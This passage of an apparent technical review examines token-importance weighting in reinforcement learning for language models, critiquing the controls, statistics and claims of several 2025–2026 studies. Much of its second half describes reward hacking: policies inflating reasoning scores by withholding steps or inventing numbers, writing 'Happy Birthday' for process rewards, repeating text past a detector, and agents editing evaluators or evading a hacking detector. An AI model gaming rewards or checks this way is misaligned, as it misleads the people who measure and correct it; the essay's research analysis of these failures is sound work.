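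The reversed runs gave the bonus to the lowest-scoring 40% of tokens. Accuracy fell from 39.4 to 37.6 with WAAD, 33.1 with FAI and 32.5 with coupled credit. Li, Dong and colleagues conclude that their scores identify decisive positions. The size of the fall is puzzling, though, because every token still had at least its normal weight. If giving low-scoring tokens 50% more weight lowers accuracy by about seven points, then training on them at normal weight should also do harm, and leaving them out should improve accuracy a great deal without any importance bonus.

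Token position may be part of the reason. In training, FAI counts only attention from tokens 10 to 100 places later, so it has nothing to count for the last ten tokens, which usually contain the answer. If the software scores those tokens as zero, the reversed runs always add weight to them. A run that weights tokens by position alone would test this.

The training curves don't help to judge how stable the gains are, because the plotted value can never fall:

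```
plotted_t = α · max(x_t, plotted_{t−1}) + (1 − α) · plotted_{t−1}
```

Here x_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t and α sets the amount of smoothing. A run that alternates between 58% and 62% climbs towards 62% on this plot, while a run that stays at 60% is drawn at 60%, so the first looks better only because it fluctuates more. The paper describes the Countdown figures as final accuracy, but reports no error bars or number of seeds for the training results. The close agreement between random credit and GRPO on maths is therefore the best available guide to the noise in the maths results, and there is no such guide for the puzzles.

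### Opposite weights that both help

The Qwen Pilot Team's training experiment in *Sparse but Critical* has only one alternative to the weights under test, but its result is unusually informative. The score is an estimate of how far the policy has moved at a token since it generated the rollout. If r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, the estimate and the weight are

```
k = r − log r − 1
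w = 1 + 0.3 · (σ(α · k) − 0.5)
```

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. In the run that boosts high divergence, α rises gradually from 0 to 50, starting at step 100. In the run that boosts low divergence, it falls from 0 to −50, starting at step 150. A token whose probability has risen by 20% ends up with a weight of 1.06 in the first run and 0.94 in the second.

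| Weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (DAPO) | 33.61 | 18.75 | 75.08 | 42.48 ± 1.35 |
| Boost low divergence | 35.90 | 19.90 | 78.97 | 44.92 ± 0.05 |
| Boost high divergence | 36.74 | 20.00 | 78.40 | 45.05 ± 0.79 |

Boosting the tokens where the policy is moving most gained about 2.5 points, and so did boosting the other tokens. The two gains differed by 0.13, and each figure is an average of three runs. If the tokens where the policy is moving most were the right ones to give extra weight, boosting the others should have hurt.

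For the same k and opposite values of α, the formula gives weights of 1 + d and 1 − d, where d is never above 0.15. Small changes to a training objective usually have roughly proportional effects, so one of these runs should have lost about as much as the other gained. When both improve by the same amount, the most likely causes are features the two runs share.

Both gains are measured against the same three DAPO baseline runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, both gains are too large. Each gain is about three standard errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but not an impossible one with so few runs. Repeating the baseline would test this. Another possibility is that any slightly uneven weighting late in training helps this model. Training with random weights that have the same range and starting step would test that.

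The two schemes might also help for separate reasons. Extra weight on tokens that are already moving could speed up useful changes, while less weight on them could keep the policy from overshooting, much as clipping does. The score would then control the speed of learning rather than measure importance. The schemes also differ in their effect on total weight, which one can only raise and the other can only lower.

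The researchers call the experiment exploratory and say that the best choice may depend on the model. They also say it supports the idea that a targeted set of tokens drives the improvement. The low-divergence run is equally good evidence for the opposite idea, so the training results support neither. Evidence that divergent tokens matter has to come from the experiments that swapped tokens between two models.

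### Shuffling and position in one experiment

The most complete set of controls comes from Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*. Their method, CompPO, builds on PPO, which computes a token's advantage from later changes in its value network's estimates. Changes further ahead count for less. CompPO lets attention decide how quickly they fade:

```
A_t = Σ_{u ≥ t}  λ^(u−t) · κ_t · κ_{t+1} · … · κ_{u−1} · δ_u
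```

Here δ_u is the change at token u, including any reward, and λ is 0.95. The gate κ lies between about 0.2 and 0.8, and is higher where the model concentrates its attention on few positions. The gate acts while the advantage is being computed, so it is not an update weight, but the same controls apply.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five seeds per setting and tested it on 500 held-out maths problems. They also replaced PPO's value network with a small one that reuses the policy's internal states and attention. The table shows all four combinations of the two gates and two value networks, along with the other controls.

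| Gate | Value network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From attention | New | 61.4 |
| Average for the position | New | 59.7 |
| Shuffled | New | 58.7 |
| Fixed at the mean, 0.61 | New | 56.4 |
| From attention | Standard | 55.2 |
| Fixed at the mean, 0.61 | Standard | 52.6 |
| None (GRPO) | None | 53.8 |

The full method scores 7.6 points higher than GRPO, but the two-by-two design shows that the attention gate accounts for only part of this gain. The gate adds 2.6 points with the standard value network and 5.0 with the new one. The 2.4-point difference is the interaction between the two components, which can't be measured by comparing only the full method with GRPO.

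Shuffled gates, which have the right values in the wrong places, recover 2.3 of the 5.0 points, and a schedule based on position recovers 3.3. The remaining 1.7 points, about a third, depend on where attention was concentrated in the particular response. Shuffling gates only among tokens at similar positions would be an even better control, because it would preserve both the schedule and the spread of the gates.

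Shuffling helps for a reason that has nothing to do with which tokens are important, but it isn't clear what that reason is. The average product of several shuffled gates is almost the same as the product of fixed gates with the same mean, so both kinds carry credit about equally far. The gate also mixes the value network's two internal estimates, so perhaps the variation stops the network from relying too much on one of them.

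The remaining 1.7 points have a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.8. With five pairs of runs, an interval this narrow implies that the differences had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. Training runs with different methods rarely agree so closely, even from the same seed, so an independent repetition would be more useful here than one would expect from the narrow interval.

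The controls show that the gates affected training, but not that they did so by sending credit to the right tokens. With the gate at its mean, a change ten tokens ahead counts for only 0.4% of its size. The value estimates fade in the same way, so even with every gate at its maximum, an accurate value network would predict a value close to zero 20 tokens before the end of a response, and responses can be 16,000 tokens long. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the final reward fades on its way back, but it fades so fast that most tokens should receive hardly any information about the answer.

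The benefit also shrinks against a stronger baseline. On seven other benchmarks, CompPO beat GRPO by 4.3 points when both trained on 16 rollouts per update. Giving GRPO 64 rollouts cut the lead to 1.5 points, although that comparison used a single GRPO run.

### Reversing the order of training

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* varies its soft weights during training with a schedule called Low2High, which first favours tokens with low attention entropy and gradually shifts the emphasis to those with high attention entropy. The rationale is that low-entropy tokens give stable updates, so starting with them might let the policy benefit later from high-entropy tokens without collapsing.

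Low2High raised the average over four maths benchmarks from 34.39 to 37.40 with attention from layer 8, 37.15 with layer 20 and 37.35 with layer 31. These gains are well beyond the variation between repeated runs and larger than any the paper reports from training on a fixed fifth of the tokens.

The three results may be similar because attention entropy ranks tokens in much the same way at every depth, or because the benefit does not depend much on the ranking. Measuring how closely the rankings agree would help to decide between these explanations. If the rankings differ substantially, the gains resemble those from the opposite weights in *Sparse but Critical*, where changing which tokens were emphasized made no difference.

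The paper's control, High2Low, uses the Low2High weights in the opposite order to test whether the policy needs the stable tokens first. But both schedules rely on attention entropy, so a difference between them could also come from the timing of large and noisy updates. Shuffling the weights within each response while keeping the Low2High schedule could test the score itself.

### What a benchmark gain can support

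The table shows the controls that accompany each study's main results.

| Study | Random | Reversed | Shuffled | Position-only | Matched total | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandoga and colleagues | Yes, by token | Yes | No | No | Roughly, through the random run | 3 |
| Li, Dong and colleagues | Yes | Yes, lowest 40% | Same as random | No | Roughly, bonus for nearly all tokens | Not given |
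| *Sparse but Critical* | No | Yes, and it helped | No | No | No | 3 |
| Shi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fixed gate with the same mean | 5 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | No | Order only | No | No | No | More than one |

Without controls, a gain over unweighted training is evidence that this score, converted to weights in this way, improved this model on these problems. That may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't show whether the score itself caused the gain or whether the heavily weighted tokens influenced the answers.

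If the real weights also beat shuffled ones, the placement of the weights must matter. The score could still be a proxy for something simpler, such as step length or the presence of digits, so the next control should use the simplest feature that correlates with the score. That feature is span length for masking, position for FAI, and possibly word frequency for attention entropy.

Good controls also need more runs, because they usually leave a smaller difference to detect. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as it did for two of the uniform baselines in the masking study, detecting a one-point difference 80% of the time takes about six runs of each kind. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 23. CompPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points and the position-only schedule by 1.7. With the same noise, detecting the smaller lead takes about 20 times as many runs.

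## What happens when a score is rewarded

A weight can act like a reward indirectly when its correlation with success differs between choices. Some methods also add the score directly to the reward, so the policy gets more reward for writing text that scores higher. If the policy can raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure, it may learn to do so, which researchers call reward hacking.

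### Two scores for a chain of reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two scores for everything a policy writes before its answer. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on that text. The researchers cut the reasoning after k of its T tokens, make the policy answer immediately, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

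```
CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k  JS( p_k , p_T )
```

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. CIR is close to zero if the policy would have given the same answer just as confidently without reasoning.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning can be followed without the question. The researchers delete the final answer from the text and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't.

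Qwen2.5-3B was trained with ordinary RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and calculations that a program can check. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements.

These scores help predict whether reasoning improves what the policy learns, as long as they aren't rewarded. In a control run, the researchers trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the policy that reasoned finished an average of 5.3 points behind the one that didn't. Where either score was high, the reasoning policy was 18 points ahead.

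Neither score requires the reasoning to be correct, though. In a separate run on hard competition maths, ordinary RLVR raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. One problem was to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. The trained policy described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5, so a reader who follows its steps gets the right answer even though the shape is wrong. Yu and colleagues present this as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning.

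### Adding the scores to the reward

In separate runs, they then added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. To save computation, they cut the reasoning at ten points for CIR instead of at every token. With a coefficient of 1, each bonus raised its own score and generally the other too, while final accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Three more CIR runs, with different seeds and a coefficient of 0.8, also ended with similar accuracy, though they learned more slowly at first. The researchers didn't repeat the SR runs because the calls to the second model cost too much.

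It is good that the bonus didn't reduce accuracy, but it could raise CIR without helping the policy get more answers right. If a policy is already confident of its answer before it reasons, CIR can rise only if the policy becomes less sure of that answer when its reasoning is cut short. The policy would then depend on text it didn't need before.

A policy could achieve this by holding back the decisive step. Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.05 before that step and 0.95 after it. The table gives the CIR, computed with ten cuts and natural logarithms, for three ways of writing the same solution.

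| What the policy writes | Cut at which the answer becomes clear | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| The solution, then a check | Third | 0.10 |
| The solution without a check | Tenth | 0.45 |
| Filler, then the solution | Tenth | 0.45 |

Either dropping the check or padding the beginning more than quadruples the score. The CIR bonus therefore discourages verification, which often comes after the policy has found its answer.

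The bonus applies to text the policy samples, so it makes high-scoring text more likely. It doesn't directly train the policy to answer badly when interrupted. Any gaming of the score would therefore probably show up in what the policy writes and in what order.

A policy can also make its answer hard to predict by inventing numbers. One ReasoningGym task asks for the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of zeros and ones alternate. In a published example, the policy trained with the CIR bonus wrote two lists of 19 and 20 seemingly arbitrary numbers, then answered 557, which is in neither list. A string that needed 557 swaps would have more than a thousand digits. Because 557 is so hard to guess from the question, cutting the text off before 557 appears would probably change the answer, and the example would score well on CIR.

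A wrong answer like this earns no reward for correctness, but GRPO can still reinforce it. Suppose all eight rollouts for a hard problem are wrong, and two have a CIR of 0.4 while the other six have 0.1. Each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only correct ones. Reducing the bonus coefficient wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. On problems the policy can't yet solve, the whole update comes from the bonus.

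### Checking whether the policy held back

Yu and colleagues anticipated that a policy could game SR by copying the question into its reasoning, which would let the second model solve the problem on its own. They computed a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question, and it rose too. They repeated the SR measurement with GPT-4.1-mini and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two models' results. But both models come from OpenAI, so the same text may cause errors in both.

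In a further check, GPT-4o-mini judged that reasoning from the bonus runs contained more concrete steps and calculations. This is weak evidence for the SR runs, because the same model supplied their reward. The evidence is more independent for the CIR runs, but a judge could easily count invented numbers as calculations.

Another published example, from one of the policies trained with a bonus, shows what these checks can miss. The task was to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. The policy wrote out a binary number with eight ones and answered 16. The correct count is 17. Since 16 is much closer to 17 than to eight, it seems that the policy didn't get its answer by counting the ones it had written. If the second model counted them, it would get eight with or without the question, and the example would have an SR of 1.

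Length is a simpler explanation that also needs a control. In the runs without a bonus, longer reasoning correlated with higher scores (0.70 for CIR and 0.59 for SR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model). A run that rewarded length alone would show how much of the rise in CIR or SR comes from writing more.

To find out whether the policy uses its reasoning, the researchers would have to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it. In the egg problem, they could replace "180" with "170" and let the policy continue. A policy that relies on the written number should answer 147, unless it corrects the error, while one whose answer was already fixed would still give 157. If the CIR bonus raised CIR but didn't make answers change more often after such edits, the policy would have learned to hold back its answer.

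Better evidence comes from runs in which the scores were not rewarded. On eight tasks where both scores had been near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, but not on its answers, and then ran ordinary RLVR. With no examples, CIR ended near 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy around 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and the runs with more examples ended at roughly 50–63% accuracy. Because neither score was rewarded, the increases are more likely to reflect a real change in how the policy solves the tasks.

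### Process rewards and the worst step

Process reward models have failed more visibly. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed them among their unsuccessful attempts, and Cheng, Qiao and colleagues investigated why they fail in *Stop Summation* (2025). They trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether each step in a solution was correct, then used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems.

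Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards. *Stop Summation* instead finds the worst step in the response and gives that step's reward to it and every earlier step, while later steps get nothing. The table compares the two rules on a made-up solution, before subtracting any baseline.

| Step | Reward | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|
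| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Outlines a plan | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Lists the quantities | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| States the answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summed credit reinforces the first three steps even though the solution fails. It also rewards padding, since adding another opening step with a reward of 0.9 would raise the total from 1.8 to 2.7. Under the minimum rule, adding that step would have no effect.

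In the experiments, the policy trained with summed credit learned to produce reasoning about the problem without solving it. Training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for the correct answer. By step 80, the average over five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30, compared with 39.5 for the untrained model. With minimum credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

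The choice of baseline caused a second behaviour. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average reward per step at every step, which penalises responses with more steps. If the average is 0.1, a five-step response with a total reward of 0.6 ends up with 0.1, while a one-step response with the same total ends up with 0.5. The policy learned to write its whole response as a single step. Computing the baseline over tokens instead of steps fixed this.

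The third behaviour appeared even with minimum credit. Around step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so it couldn't penalise a response for stopping there. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the process reward alone.

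The minimum rule stops rewarding pleasant extra steps, but it may encourage responses that attempt nothing, because each real step is another chance to get a low score. It is also unclear why the rule delayed hacking for so long. Two possible reasons are that it keeps credit from growing with the number of steps and that it concentrates blame on the worst step. Averaging the step rewards would have only the first effect, so a training run with averages could separate the two effects.

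Adding a reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable under the minimum rule. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed reward averaged 53.3 on the five benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for process rewards alone and 48.3 for rewarding only correct answers. Almost all of that lead comes from AMC 2023, where the model trained with the mixed reward solved nine more of the 40 problems than either alternative. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages are within 0.7 points. Each figure comes from the best saved checkpoint, so the 49.3 doesn't reflect performance after the policy started writing "Happy Birthday". The evidence that rewarding correct answers helped prevent hacking is therefore in the training curves rather than the benchmark scores.

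A policy can exploit a reward even when the correct answers are known. At step 361 of a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled, the answer checker began to accept some long, repetitive responses, and by step 365 accuracy had collapsed. The researchers then gave no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

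Process rewards can also come from running tests instead of asking a model. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 122 billion parameters to complete tasks in a Linux terminal, and rewarded it for the number of tests its work passed. The agent solved 64.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. An earlier attempt at training with a pass-or-fail reward never improved on its starting point. Because an agent could still earn reward by passing easy tests without finishing the task, the researchers removed tasks with weak tests and monitored the length of the agent's attempts. The benchmark used separate tasks and counted only those the agent resolved, so partial credit can't explain the gain.

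### Rewarding confidence

A policy can earn a reward for confidence without any external check that its answers are correct. Suppose it faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. It answers correctly 70% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its accuracy is 61%. If each answer is rewarded by the probability the policy assigned to it, training favours whichever answer was already more likely on each question. Eventually the policy always gets the 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong.

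Accuracy rises to 70% and then stops improving. A majority vote over many samples would have reached the same accuracy without training, because the reward contains no information about which answers are correct. The policy's confidence also stops being informative. Its preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.7 on the questions it tends to get right and 0.6 on the others, and both probabilities reach 1 by the end of training.

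If training continues, the policy can still raise the reward by changing how it writes. Suppose the reward is higher when the average predictive entropy per token is lower. A 100-token solution has 20 tokens with an entropy of 0.7 and 80 with an entropy of 0.01, which gives an average of 0.148. Adding 100 tokens of repetition with an entropy of 0.001 roughly halves the average, to 0.075. In the *Stop Summation* run, repetition was rewarded only when an answer checker mistakenly accepted it, but here it would raise the reward even if no checker made a mistake. An early gain in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a later collapse.

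Rewarding high entropy has the opposite weakness, because it rewards the policy for being undecided between the words "So" and "First" just as it does for considering two different methods.

### Rewarding counterfactual credit

A reward based on what happens without a step should be harder to game. Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, tries this with agents that search, read documents and use tools. The method selects up to eight actions in each attempt at a task and, for each one, deletes or paraphrases it, substitutes different evidence, or alters a tool's output. A frozen copy of the policy continues from both the original and the edited version, and the difference in success becomes the action's credit. The method adds this credit to both the reward and the advantage.

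Freezing the copy limits one kind of gaming, because the policy can't immediately increase an action's credit by continuing badly when that action is left out. But the method replaces the copy with the current policy every 200 updates, so such a change could still increase the credit later.

The altered action also has to be reasonable, since almost any action looks valuable compared with a nonsensical one. A validity gate therefore rejects alterations that have the wrong format or too little support in the evidence. The table shows the effect of removing the gate and other parts of the method. Hacking includes editing the evaluator, exploiting leaked metadata or finishing with unsupported claims. The last column shows results for kinds of attack that were not in the detector's training data.

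| Version | Task success | Hacking | Hacking, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| No validity gate | 77.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| No counterfactual reward | 72.4% | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| No constraints | 77.1% | 12.9% | 18.6% |

The constraints explicitly limit tampering, unsupported claims, skipped verification and other unwanted behaviour. Removing them raises hacking by 9 points, while removing the gate raises it by 1.3 points. The low hacking rate therefore depends much more on penalising hacks directly than on filtering the counterfactuals.

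Training also penalised the detector's score, which rewarded the policy for evading the detector. Two further checks partly address this problem. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced each attempt found hacking in 4.6% of cases. When another model wrote prompts designed to evade the detector, the measured rate rose to 7.1%. The corresponding rates were 8.1% and 10.8% for a baseline that trained on the same counterfactual continuations but learned an ordinary process score from them.

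Increasing the coefficient of the counterfactual reward from 0.6 to 0.9 raised hacking from 3.9% to 5.8% and lowered task success to 77.2%. Cutting the coefficient to 0.3 also raised hacking, to 5.4%, so the increase at 0.9 is not clear evidence of gaming under stronger pressure. Small differences in these results deserve caution, because the paper reports its experiment on how often to refresh the frozen copy in two places, and task success with 400 updates between refreshes is 78.1% in one and 77.5% in the other.

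A step's effect on success can be a bad reward even when it is measured perfectly. If an agent finds a fact in one document, and deleting that reading step lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.2, the step gets a credit of 0.7. If the agent also confirms the fact in a second document, deleting either step changes little, so both get almost no credit. The deletion test therefore rewards relying on a single source, much as CIR rewards skipping a check. The constraint on skipped verification may counteract this.

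In a later version of the paper, Meng no longer adds the credit to the reward and uses it only to compute the advantage, because adding it changes the policy's training objective. Restoring the extra reward lowered performance on multi-step questions from 36.8% to 35.9%, counting only answers with the right supporting evidence. With eight runs of each kind, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it only weakly supports the change.

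### When gaming doesn't last

Whether a policy games a flawed reward may depend on how much it can gain. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a researcher tried to make a model with half a billion parameters cheat at Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word. Tiles turn green for correct letters in the right place and yellow for correct letters in the wrong place. The flawed rewards gave points for coloured tiles, and some gave more for yellow than for green.

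Seven GRPO runs failed to produce a policy that was still cheating at the end. Under the early rewards, collecting tiles earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing normally, and the policy mostly became a better player. In one run, its win rate rose from 57.5% to 68.0%.

The researcher then combined a bonus for yellow tiles with a reward that added up over turns, which raised the advantage of cheating to about 1.2. This time the policy began to prolong its games. Between groups 60 and 80 of training, the average game lengthened to six turns, the maximum, and the reward reached 2.75. By group 100, the average game had shortened to 3.75 turns and the reward had fallen to 1.73. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't produce lasting cheating either.

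A small reward may explain the early failures, but it can't explain why the policy stopped using a strategy that was earning a much larger one. GRPO's comparison within each group may be part of the reason. Once all eight games last six turns, none gets an advantage for its length, so the update no longer favours long games. Chance is another possibility, because the study used one seed per setting. Whether the hack counts as successful also depends on when training stopped, and a checkpoint from around group 80 might have qualified.

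The model could learn the exploit. When the researcher trained it on examples from a scripted player that collected yellow tiles before solving, the flawed reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527. The model looked better by win rate alone, which rose from 53.0% to 64.5%, but a score that also counts speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

An earlier version of this policy also seemed to be a successful hack, because its win rate rose and its speed-adjusted score fell by 0.051. When the researcher repeated the training and tested each policy on the same hidden words as the starting model, these changes were −0.002 and +0.002, so the researcher withdrew the claim.

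## Whether a score stays valid as the policy changes

An importance score that passes its tests on the starting model may fail a thousand steps later. The policy may drift until the score no longer picks out the tokens that matter for the current policy. The score may degenerate, giving nearly every token the same weight or giving a few tokens almost all the weight without good reason. The policy may also come to write text that earns favourable weights, which would be a form of proxy gaming, although most scores only multiply updates and never enter the reward, so training doesn't directly favour text that scores higher. Researchers have observed drift and some degeneration, but there seems to be no published demonstration of a policy gaming a score that only sets weights.

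### Drift

Wang and colleagues measured how predictive entropy changed as they trained Qwen3-14B. They ran each saved checkpoint over the same responses, which the final model had written, and compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The starting and final models shared 86.67% of those positions, compared with the 20% expected by chance. So the ranking by entropy changed little during training when the text was held fixed.

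The score also changes unevenly. Overlap with the starting model fell from 98.7% at step 112 to 93.0% at step 160, stayed there until step 800, and then dropped to 87.5% by step 864. Someone who checked the score only at steps 160 and 800 would have found it stable and missed two drops, including one of the two largest changes in the run, which came just after step 800.

Scores based on how far the policy has moved are bound to change more. *Sparse but Critical* tracked the tokens where Qwen2.5-Math-7B diverged from its base model during training. The overlap between each checkpoint's set of divergent tokens and the final set rose gradually, then sharply near the end. This doesn't establish that early measurements pick the wrong tokens, because the overlap measure (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) can't distinguish growth from replacement. Suppose the final set has 100 tokens.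 If the early set has 10 tokens and all of them are in the final set, the overlap is 0.10 and the early score was merely incomplete. If the early set has 100 tokens and only 18 of them are in the final set, the overlap is also 0.10, but the early score was mostly wrong. Reporting the share of early tokens that stay in the final set would show which happened.

A score can also stay the same while its relation to learning changes. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, the tokens with the lowest and highest attention entropy remained well separated throughout training. The paper defines these groups by rank within each response, which guarantees their order but not the size of the gap. But the low-entropy group's gradient became less like the gradient from all tokens, with their cosine similarity declining from about 0.7 early in training. Random groups of the same size stayed the most closely aligned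 with the gradient from all tokens, so the decline isn't just noise from using a fifth of the tokens.

The paper also divided tokens into ten bands by attention entropy and measured how much each band contributed to the full update. The upper bands often contributed most in the early and middle stages, and the others became more prominent at other times. This is a good argument against fixing a set of important tokens at the start, but it doesn't show which schedule to use. The low-entropy-first schedule, Low2High, averaged 37.15 and the reverse order averaged 36.85, a difference well within the variation between runs. The reverse order scored lower on AIME (3.78 against 9.75), but the gap is only about two problems.

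### Scores that degenerate

Predictive entropy often falls during training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that it fell in Qwen2.5-7B during the stage when accuracy was rising fastest. *Sparse but Critical* found that entropy collapses under the standard clipping limit but rises steadily under DAPO's higher one.

When scores fall, the effect on the weights depends on how the method converts scores into weights. With a fixed cutoff, fewer tokens qualify over time. If the method always keeps the top 20%, the cutoff falls instead. If it drops from 0.672 to 0.09, tokens still count as forks even where the policy already picks the same one of two options 98% of the time.

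The average can also hide changes at the extremes. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images. The model's average entropy fell between steps 140 and 220, while tokens with entropy above 6.8 became more common. If the unit is nats, 6.8 corresponds to about 900 equally likely tokens. The report suggests that these high-entropy tokens may reflect exploration, but they could equally be places where the output has become incoherent. A weight proportional to entropy would give each of them at least ten times the weight of a token at 0.672.

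*ARCA* describes another cause, unrelated to what the policy learns to write. Many projects train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains only a small added set of parameters, the adapter. The paper argues that the adapter can change the model's predictions only slightly, so scores computed from those predictions mostly reflect the frozen model. Dividing each score by the total for the response can then either make the weights nearly uniform or magnify tiny differences between tokens. Suppose three tokens have divergence scores of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. If the software adds a constant of 0.1 to each score before dividing, the weights are 0.336, 0.332 and 0.332. If the constant is negligible, they are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so a difference of 0.001 doubles a token's weight.

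The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 steps with each kind of weight. The table shows two measures of how concentrated the weights were, averaged over training. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all weights are equal and close to 1 when a few tokens have nearly all the weight. The effective-token ratio is the fraction of tokens that would give the same concentration if they shared all the weight equally.

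| Weights | Gini coefficient | Effective-token ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.000 | 1.000 | 62.0% |
| Surprisal (minus the log of the token's probability) | 0.941 | 0.052 | 52.0% |
| Fall in entropy after the token | 0.920 | 0.073 | 60.0% |
| Divergence from the frozen model | 0.939 | 0.055 | 56.5% |
| ARCA | 0.490 | 0.334 | 59.0% |

The three scores based on predictions put nearly all the weight on a few tokens rather than flattening. The paper calls this spurious sparsity, but it might have happened without an adapter. Suppose a tenth of the tokens are uncertain, with surprisals that follow an exponential distribution, and the rest are certain. Surprisal weights then have a Gini coefficient of 0.95 and an effective-token ratio of 0.05, almost exactly the measured values. Ordinary RLVR also changes the policy's predictions at only a small share of positions, so concentrated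 divergence weights may be accurate. The experiment lacked the control it most needs, a run that trained all the parameters.

ARCA's own weights come from how far the adapter shifts the model's internal state at each token. Their concentration is between the extremes, but this doesn't show that the weight is on the right tokens, since random weights from an exponential distribution would have a Gini coefficient of 0.50. The accuracies don't show this either, because each comes from one seed and has a standard error of about 3.5 points on 200 problems.

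The paper notes that if a weighting scheme shows no benefit with LoRA, the adapter may be the cause, and the same scheme might work when all the parameters are trainable. A score therefore needs to be validated again when the training method changes, as well as when the policy does.

### Text that earns favourable weights

Gaming a weight is harder than gaming a reward. Every earlier token that helped to raise a score gets credit when the score is part of the reward, but when the score only multiplies updates, a token gets no credit for raising the weights of other tokens. It can gain from its own weight, but a high weight also magnifies the penalty when the answer is wrong, so the token has to score higher in successes than in failures, as in the algebra example.

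Scoring tokens by the attention they receive from later text could reinforce habits that don't help, because successful solutions may refer back to equations that failed ones abandon. Suppose a policy sometimes labels an equation by writing "call this (1)". If the label gets a high weight only when later steps use it, it may get more weight in successful solutions than in failed ones, so labelling could become more common even if it doesn't help.

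The closest thing to a published warning comes from Shi and colleagues, whose CompPO method uses attention-based gates to control how far credit travels back through a response. They write that a policy could learn attention patterns that "manipulate the estimator without improving task behavior", and that blocking gradients through the gates doesn't rule this out over many iterations. They present this as a risk and report no case of it. A policy also has more ways to game CompPO than a simple weight, because a token's advantage depends on later gates as well as its own.

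At the end of Shi and colleagues' training runs, the gates averaged 0.64 in correct responses and 0.57 in incorrect ones. Over ten tokens, that difference lets about three times as much credit through in a correct response. This link between score and success could favour one style of writing over another, but it isn't evidence of gaming. Correct solutions may involve more focused attention, and the gap may have existed before training. Similarly, He and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens are more common in failed rollouts, and no one has suggested that this results from gaming. Shi and colleagues report the gap only for the final checkpoints, so we can't tell whether it grew during training.

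The closest experimental evidence concerns token weights that arise unintentionally. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a 30-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only some of its components. Training systems typically generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In this model the mismatch grew during training, even though both programs had the same parameters. The researchers argue that the mismatch acts as a set of token weights, which adds a spurious term to the training objective and pushes the policy towards parameters that increase the mismatch.

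Correcting the weights, without changing either program, markedly slowed the growth. Growth was faster with stricter token-level clipping, which sets some tokens' updates to zero, although at step 400 the strictest setting clipped only 0.35% of tokens and the loosest 0.13%. A method that clips whole responses had a clipping rate of 8.5% but didn't show the same growth, so the effect seems to depend more on which updates the method removes than on how many.

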